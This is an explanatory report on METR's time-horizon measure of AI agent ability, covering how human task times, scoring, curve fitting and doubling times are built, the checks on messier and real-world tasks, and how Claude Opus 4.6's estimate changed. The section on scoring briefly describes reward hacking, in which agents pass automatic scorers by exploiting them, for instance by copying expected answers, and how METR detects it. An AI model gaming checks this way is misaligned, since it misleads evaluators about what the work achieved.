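# Measuring AI agents by how long a task takes a person, and whether the results hold outside company tests

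## What it means to measure an AI system by task length

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. It works through a job in many steps instead of giving a single answer. Researchers increasingly rate agents by how long a task can get before the agent fails too often, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

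*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes of human working time. By November 2026, leading models had reached about a human work week on tasks that a program can check, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### The trouble with percentages

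The older measure is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. A score of 70% has no unit. It may refer to school arithmetic on one benchmark and graduate physics on another, and it doesn't show which jobs the model could take over. Kwa and colleagues also object that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that no one would pay to have solved. They add that some benchmark makers deliberately kept problems that existing models got wrong, which biases comparisons in favour of people. They also note that a test easy enough to measure GPT-2, from 2019, reveals little about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

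Benchmarks also saturate when the best models solve nearly everything in a test, so that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. They use the result, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On a test of 500 questions where the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.92, in their highest band for saturation. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

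That share deserves some caution because the formula treats large tests as much smaller than they are, counting 500 questions as about 22. This keeps a few giant benchmarks from dominating the rest. With all 500 counted, the same two scores give an index of 0.17, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts on their data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but more than four in five moved to a different band, usually a neighbouring one.

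Task length puts very different tasks on a single scale. In the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours. A critical essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark" that could rate roughly any model on roughly any task.

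*How to game the METR plot*, another critical essay, welcomes the move from accuracy to length but suggests that the horizon may carry little information beyond accuracy. This criticism has some merit, because METR computes a horizon from passes and fails on a fixed set of tasks, together with the human times. When two models attempt the same set, the one that passes more will usually get the longer horizon. The human times make the pass rate easier to picture by expressing it as a task length.

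*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from handling 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller improvement for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

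### Human time, run time and estimates after the fact

People use "hours" for three quite different things when they write about agents.

The time horizon is measured in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task. METR measures human time by paying people, called baseliners, to do tasks under timed conditions, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Baseliners in the 2025 study had about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 of 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these estimates are mostly for the long tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models.

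Even the measured times are open to dispute, because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which is how long the longest horizon among leading models takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis.

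Run time is how long the agent itself works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports run times for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 42 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from the same period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that these figures don't conflict, because METR's estimate describes the difficulty of a task for a person. Run time is an awkward measure of ability because a better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that is making no progress can keep running for hours.

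The remaining kind of figure is an estimate, made after a project is finished, of how long people would have needed to do it. Nobody has timed people doing the same work, so there is no measured time to check the estimate against. These estimates also tend to cover projects that succeeded, so the success rate is unknown.

Suppose an insurance company has an agent move an old claims program into a modern programming language. The agent works for 3 hours overnight. A contractor who has never seen the program does the same job from the same instructions in 40 hours. The head of the department estimates that two staff engineers would have spent three months on it, or about 1,000 hours. All three figures can be accurate. The two human figures differ because the contractor only had to make the new program pass its tests, while the department head is also counting meetings, code reviews and questions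 from the claims office. Only the 40 hours are human time in METR's sense, and they are not a horizon, because one success on one task doesn't show how often the agent would succeed on similar tasks.

### Who decides that the task is done

To estimate a horizon, METR needs a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with known or estimated human completion times. It also needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, returning the result of each action before the next. The resulting horizon describes the model and scaffold together. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent attempts each task six times independently, and METR then fits a curve that predicts success from how long a task takes a person.

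A program scores each run, for instance by testing whether the agent's code gives the right outputs. Automatic scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but it allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, for instance by finding the file of expected answers and copying them. METR looks for reward hacking with language models and keyword searches, and people review the suspicious runs. When it revised its suite in January 2026, METR also changed or removed tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack (METR, 2026).

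Holistic scoring measures what a user of the work would want to know, which is whether it is good, fits with the rest of the project and can be used as it stands. METR acknowledges on its results page that agents do substantially worse on this than on automatic scoring. One likely reason is that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and AI companies train their models heavily on such exercises. Thomas Kwa, who is listed first on the 2025 paper, explains this in a note on the limits of time horizon that METR (2026) published in January. To build an automatically graded test that does not overstate the models' ability at all, METR would have to make more realistic exercises than the companies do, which Kwa says "is hard".

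### Misreadings that METR corrects

A model with a two-hour horizon will complete some much longer tasks and fail some short ones, but the measure is easy to misstate. The research group Epoch AI republishes METR's results, and its *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete" before explaining the method correctly a few lines later.

A horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own, as METR's results page and Kwa's note both point out at the start. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write code in one go where a programmer would write, run and rewrite it, and they have less to look up.

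An AI with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do the work of an eight-hour day. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons elsewhere can be far shorter. In METR's January note, horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's tasks also have clear goals and a definite end, and the agent does not have to deal with colleagues. Real jobs are messier, and agents do worse on the messier tasks even within METR's suite.

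How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors, who are competent but new to the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The agents' success rates in that experiment were consistent with their time horizons when tasks were measured by the contractors' times, but lower than the horizons predicted when tasks were measured by the maintainers' times.

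METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each and finish within the hour. The same applies to searching an enormous text for a few facts, which can also be divided among many people. A long task in METR's sense is hard to split this way. A typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers what has already been tried can understand.

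The 50% in a time horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, though it is easily misread as an even chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the failures. A user could hand over the reliable third with some confidence, but can't tell from the horizon which tasks those are.

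For this reason, a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task. As METR points out in its January note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. METR cannot measure horizons at 99%. Kwa estimates that doing so would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

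People also read the numbers too precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To find this interval, which shows how far the estimate could move by chance, METR repeatedly redrew its sample of tasks at random and recalculated the horizon, and 95% of the results fell inside that range. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The range widens as the suite saturates, because few tasks remain that are hard enough to show where a strong model begins to fail. The measure has no upper limit in theory, but in practice it is limited by the supply of long tasks, and by its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged suite nearly saturated.

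Kwa trusts the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, more than any one model's figure, but he is wary of extending it to horizons of months or years. When he wrote his note, METR's tasks were self-contained and involved no interaction with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. He says the existing tasks cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback that a manager would give a human employee.

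The same doubt applies to much shorter tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this question has already been answered. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because those METR-style estimates are converted from a general index of model capability, not measured by METR. But even a gap a tenth of that size would matter to anyone planning around these figures. Researchers therefore need to find out which durations hold when someone other than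 the developer sets the task or judges the result.

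## METR's first time horizon, March 2025: how the number is built

METR announced the time horizon on 19 March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Kwa and colleagues presented a later edition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, adding "Software" to the title and OpenAI's o3 to the results. Both editions use the same task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1). METR has since moved to larger suites, but its January 2026 suite, TH1.1, kept the original procedure.

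### The 170 tasks

More than half of TH1, 97 tasks, comes from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people from a minute to about 30 hours. One task, with a human time of 56 minutes, requires the agent to work out from example files how someone converted data from one format to another and write a Python script that does the same.

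Another seven tasks come from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), which covers machine learning research. METR rates all seven at eight hours. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a task in which someone has scrambled a neural network's embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the model. The agent must undo as much of the damage as it can.

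The remaining 66 tasks are the Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA. These are single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password when one is named "credentials.txt". METR wrote them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute. Without very short tasks, these models would have no horizon, and the record would have covered about two years instead of six. An early METR graph, based only on HCAST tasks and on models released within six months of each other, forecast time horizons for the following year ranging from 30 minutes to two years. One of the paper's authors recalls this graph in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critical post by someone who had written a task for METR.

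METR's staff wrote the SWAA tasks before running models on them, to avoid favouring any model. They began with 71 and dropped five that more than one baseliner had failed. The suite still has a gap, because SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes. If a model's true horizon lies in between, it is hard to estimate.

Rein tells Filan that METR concentrated on software because it worries most about AI systems that can do AI research or cyberattacks, because developers put much of their effort into these fields, and because a program can check the results. He accepts that this focus will overstate what AI can do in fields that developers have neglected. Human time is also a poor guide to how hard some kinds of task are for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics,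 which people do quickly but which may be hard for AI systems.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others.

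That setup added seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt, too much to time a two-second task accurately. So for SWAA, METR employees used a web app with a timer that started after the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. METR used different rules for RE-Bench because its tasks have no natural end. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the pass mark for agents was the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be a little high.

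Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR left the failures out when it calculated human times. It had too few attempts on each task to estimate how a person's chance of success grows with the time spent. Many failures also seemed to have little to do with the task. Some participants lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to something easier.

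Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In an example from the contributor's post, one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours. Both would be assigned about the same human time, because baseliners stop at around eight hours and only successes count. Kwa and colleagues agree that the bias exists and is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. The bias understates what AI systems can do, because a model gets credit for a shorter task than the one it completed.

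Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models. It came to about an hour and a half, although METR was paying the baseliners to work for up to eight hours. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons they left out the failures, and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would put o3, at 110 minutes, ahead of the professionals.

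When several people succeeded at a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. For three people, this means multiplying the times and taking the cube root. If two of them take one hour each and the third takes eight, the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, while the geometric mean is 2 hours. Completion times tend to have a long tail of slow attempts, and Rein says METR did not want these to dominate the average. Kwa and colleagues add that the geometric mean predicts the models' performance better.

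METR's researchers watched 50 of the recordings to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human times for short tasks therefore include a fixed amount of time that has little to do with how hard the work is.

For the 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline, METR estimated the human time from similar tasks and from test runs under looser conditions. One task contributor distrusts these estimates (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*). No baseliner ever completed the contributor's task, so METR relied largely on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard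 one.

When the contributor reran the analysis without any of the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed. This is probably because the models of the time failed nearly all of these tasks, and when a model always fails a task, it matters little whether the task takes a person 10 hours or 18. The contributor points out that errors in the time estimates could become important once later agents start to succeed at these tasks.

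### Running and scoring the agents

Most models worked in a simple scaffold that let them run Python and Bash commands until they submitted an answer or used up their budget. OpenAI's o1 did poorly with it, so METR gave o1 a more elaborate scaffold, in which the model proposes six commands, scores them, and runs the best. METR developed its scaffolds on separate tasks to avoid tuning them to the test.

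METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for other models. Some of the horizons may therefore be too low.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. GPT-2 can take in too little text at once to work in the scaffold, so METR gave it zeros on HCAST and RE-Bench without running it. That seems safe, since the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero on the same tasks.

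METR then reduced every run to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding scale, such as making a program faster, it set the pass mark at roughly human performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think partial scores make recent models look too good, because getting half marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time. But a strict pass mark ignores partial progress, even on an eight-hour research task.

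### From passes and fails to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the probability of success and t is the task's human time. For each agent, METR estimates the 50% horizon, h, and the slope, β. The slope measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is one half.

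The approach comes from item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. Exam analysts normally work out how hard each question is from the answers people give. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so the result is in minutes and an agent's horizon doesn't depend on which other agents took the test.

To find the horizon at some other success rate, write out σ using natural logarithms:

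p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Inverting both sides and subtracting 1 gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β. Solving for t then gives the p-horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, its probability of success is h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, two thirds of the time at 30 minutes and one third of the time at two hours. Each doubling of the task length halves the odds of success, for example from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 2 to 1 at 30 minutes.

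The slope strongly affects reliability. If the agent's 50% horizon were still an hour, its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes with a slope of 2 and less than 4 minutes with a slope of one half. The example with a slope of 1 is close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which METR cannot measure. For the agent in the example, it is 36 seconds, which reflects the assumed shape of the curve much more than any observed performance.

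The fit has visible flaws even in the middle. Success rates jump at around one minute, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. Still, the logarithm of human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate across the tasks.

METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. One HCAST family, for example, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make the others. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword tasks would each have a weight of one third and together count as three tasks.

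METR calculates its margins of error with a bootstrap, the repeated random redrawing described earlier. It draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and repeats this 10,000 times. An agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information about the agent than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Drawing only the runs would therefore make the results look far too certain. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of TH1.1 data found that all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, while a close variant of METR's formula predicts about 60%.

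METR describes the usual error in its horizon estimates as about a factor of two in each direction. But the errors are shared between models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks will lengthen every model's estimated horizon. This shifts the whole trend line up without making it much steeper, so Kwa and colleagues trust its slope more than any single point on it.

### Two seconds to 110 minutes

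The horizons for the three oldest models below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's first data set. The rest are from Kwa and colleagues.

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 2024 | 18 minutes |
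| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |

To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. In the March edition, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Adding o3 changed the doubling time to 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. Both round to seven months. Exponential growth fits the horizons of the 12 frontier models very closely, while linear growth fits them badly.

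The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, but was only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. In the formula, this corresponds to a slope of about 0.8 to 1. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, uses this gap to explain why models that beat experts on exams still gave people limited help in their daily work. The best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks that take them a few minutes.

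Longer horizons seem to have come partly from better recovery after mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1 by what went wrong. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, for example by submitting a solution without checking it. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because the tasks it failed were harder.

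It was already unclear whether progress had sped up. o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, and exploratory work on the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, though from very little data. METR's later task suites have also shown faster growth. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, Kwa and colleagues expected it to reach one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029. On the faster trend, it would reach that length as early as 2027.

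These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the measured horizons. METR notes that if all its measurements were ten times too high, the month-long horizon would arrive only about two years later, because a tenfold difference is just over three doublings. But if the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would double.

Models may also have seen some of the tasks, or their solutions, in training. The HCAST contributor kept only tasks that METR had never made public and at first got a much later forecast. A METR author replied that this left 32 of the 170 tasks and removed all the very short ones. METR reran the analysis with SWAA put back and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, though with very wide error bars. Leaked tasks therefore don't seem to have created the trend, but there are too few private tasks to show whether leaks made it steeper.

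In the same discussion, another of the paper's authors ranks its claims from the one METR is most confident in to the one it is least confident in: the existence of some exponential trend on METR's tasks, the exact doubling time, the horizons of particular models, and how far any of this applies to real software work. The paper checks the last of these in three ways.

### Messier tasks

To see how much the messiness of real work matters, two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that make work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent is working, an opponent that exploits weak play, and the lack of any way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

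Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Kwa and colleagues estimate that each extra point of messiness lowers the success rate by roughly 8%. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves of the suite rose by about 40 percentage points between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2025.

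This is decent evidence against the idea that agents were improving only on the tidiest problems, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the authors estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The data don't show how agents would do on work that messy, or whether they were getting better at it. The messier tasks also tended to be longer, and there were very few short, messy ones to compare with the rest.

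The estimate of 8% per point may also apply only to the models of the time. The researchers chose features they expected to give those models trouble, so the penalty could be smaller for later models with different weaknesses.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for an AI. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents and made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50% of runs. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", while the file was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The new instructions left the phrase out, so o1 searched more broadly.

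### Bug reports from public projects

The second check used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from problems users reported in large open-source programs such as Django and matplotlib. METR did not write these tasks, and other people had already sorted them by estimated completion time into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. METR gave each group a single time and calculated horizons for six models from their published results.

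The horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates largely explain the faster growth, so they had baseliners attempt six of the tasks to check. Four tasks from the group labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to the group. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours, close to the assigned time.

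The estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Having to learn the code first would lengthen a five-minute repair proportionally much more than a three-hour one. If the times for easy tasks are too short, the early, weaker models, which mostly solve easy tasks, also get horizons that are too short, and this makes the trend line steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench (51 minutes) than on METR's tasks (39 minutes).

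The comparison therefore supports rapid growth on tasks that METR didn't design, but it can't independently measure the doubling time. It still relies on automatic scoring, because SWE-bench Verified excludes problems that a program could not check. That scoring doesn't show whether the projects' maintainers would accept the agents' repairs.

### METR's own code

For the last check, METR took five recent issues (requests for a repair or an improvement, such as a change to the bootstrap) from its own analysis code. Staff had needed the work done anyway, and nobody had selected the issues for being easy to grade. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so METR split it, for a total of six tasks.

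The maintainers, who look after the code, reviewed the results by hand as if a colleague had submitted them. Work they could add to the project without changes scored 1. Work with only minor blemishes scored 0.75, work that needed small corrections before it could be added scored 0.25, and work that took the wrong approach scored 0. METR had both maintainers and outside contractors grade the work, and maintainers agreed with each other much more closely.

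Contractors attempted four of the six tasks, and METR compared their times with the maintainers' times. The last three columns give the agents' average scores, over 5 to 12 attempts each.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
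| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent scored zero on the two remaining tasks, which took maintainers 20 minutes and almost four hours. Contractors sometimes did poorly too. The one who spent 113 minutes on Issue 8 scored 0.25.

The formula from earlier shows roughly how much better the agents' results fit the contractors' times than the maintainers'. With a slope of 1 and the horizons in the first table, the maintainers' times predict success rates on these four tasks of 56% for GPT-4o, 79% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% for o1. The contractors' times predict 10%, 25% and 31%. The agents' actual average scores were 0.09, 0.36 and 0.43. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't quite the same as success rates, but the predictions from the maintainers' times are clearly much too high.

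However, four tasks is a very small sample, and the averages hide how much the results varied. Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers, who only had to write short comments in ten files, but no agent completed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors needed roughly similar times for all four tasks, but o1 did well on two and failed the other two. The check makes it hard to interpret a horizon as the amount of an experienced employee's time that an agent could replace, but it is much weaker evidence that a contractor's time predicts success on any particular job.

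The contractors and the agents also had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and had to look up what bootstrapping was. The models knew these things but struggled to take account of the rest of the code. A model that got better at this could therefore improve a great deal on real repairs, even if its horizon on self-contained tasks barely changed.

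## Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026: how far one model's figure moves with the analysis

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and put the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, the longest it had published. Two weeks later it lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Other reasonable analyses of the same results give figures from about 5 to 11 hours. These differences come entirely from the choice of tasks, the human completion times and the statistics, since the model and its answers stayed the same.

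### A new suite with more long tasks

METR used TH1.1, a task suite then three weeks old. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It revised the task, the human time or both for another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

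The additional long tasks narrowed the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed. The TH1 figures below come from METR's running record and differ slightly from those in the 2025 paper.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
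| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The trend became steeper because estimates for the oldest models fell and those for newer models rose. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days on TH1.1, compared with 165 days on TH1. Among those released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, compared with 109. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models.

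METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were already in TH1.

### From 14.5 hours to 12

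METR published its first time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026) repeated METR's warning that the task suite was saturated and the measurement noisy, but its headline described the time horizon as "14.5 Hours Autonomous Coding", the misreading that METR warns against.

The 80% horizon was only 1 hour 3 minutes. The two horizons together reveal the slope of METR's curve. According to the formula in the previous section, the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), so dividing the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon gives 4^(1/β). Taking logarithms, with both horizons in minutes:

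β = ln 4 / ln(870/63) ≈ 0.53

This curve is unusually flat. With a slope of 1, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would have corresponded to an 80% horizon of more than three and a half hours.

Part of the flatness was METR's mistake. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains it in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note that METR published in March 2026. To fit a curve, METR meant to find the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Its code instead maximised

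C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed results. Subtracting β² is a form of regularization, a penalty that statisticians often use to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it pulled the slope towards zero, and Barry sees no good reason for doing that.

A flatter curve can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon and shorten a weak model's. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, which is odds of 3 to 1. With a slope of 1, the odds fall in proportion to task length and reach 1 to 1 at 12 hours, which is the 50% horizon. With a slope of one half, they fall with the square root of task length, and the 50% horizon is 36 hours. The 80% horizon, however, shortens from 3 hours to 2 hours 15 minutes. For a weak agent that succeeds on 25% of four-minute tasks, the same change of slope shortens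 the 50% horizon from 80 seconds to 27.

The penalty therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which would make progress look somewhat faster than it was. METR calculated the January doubling times before it corrected the error.

On 3 March METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and that of Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also describes the results without using a curve. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. This count still relies on METR's time estimates, but not on assumptions about tasks longer than those in the suite.

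### Slips on easy tasks

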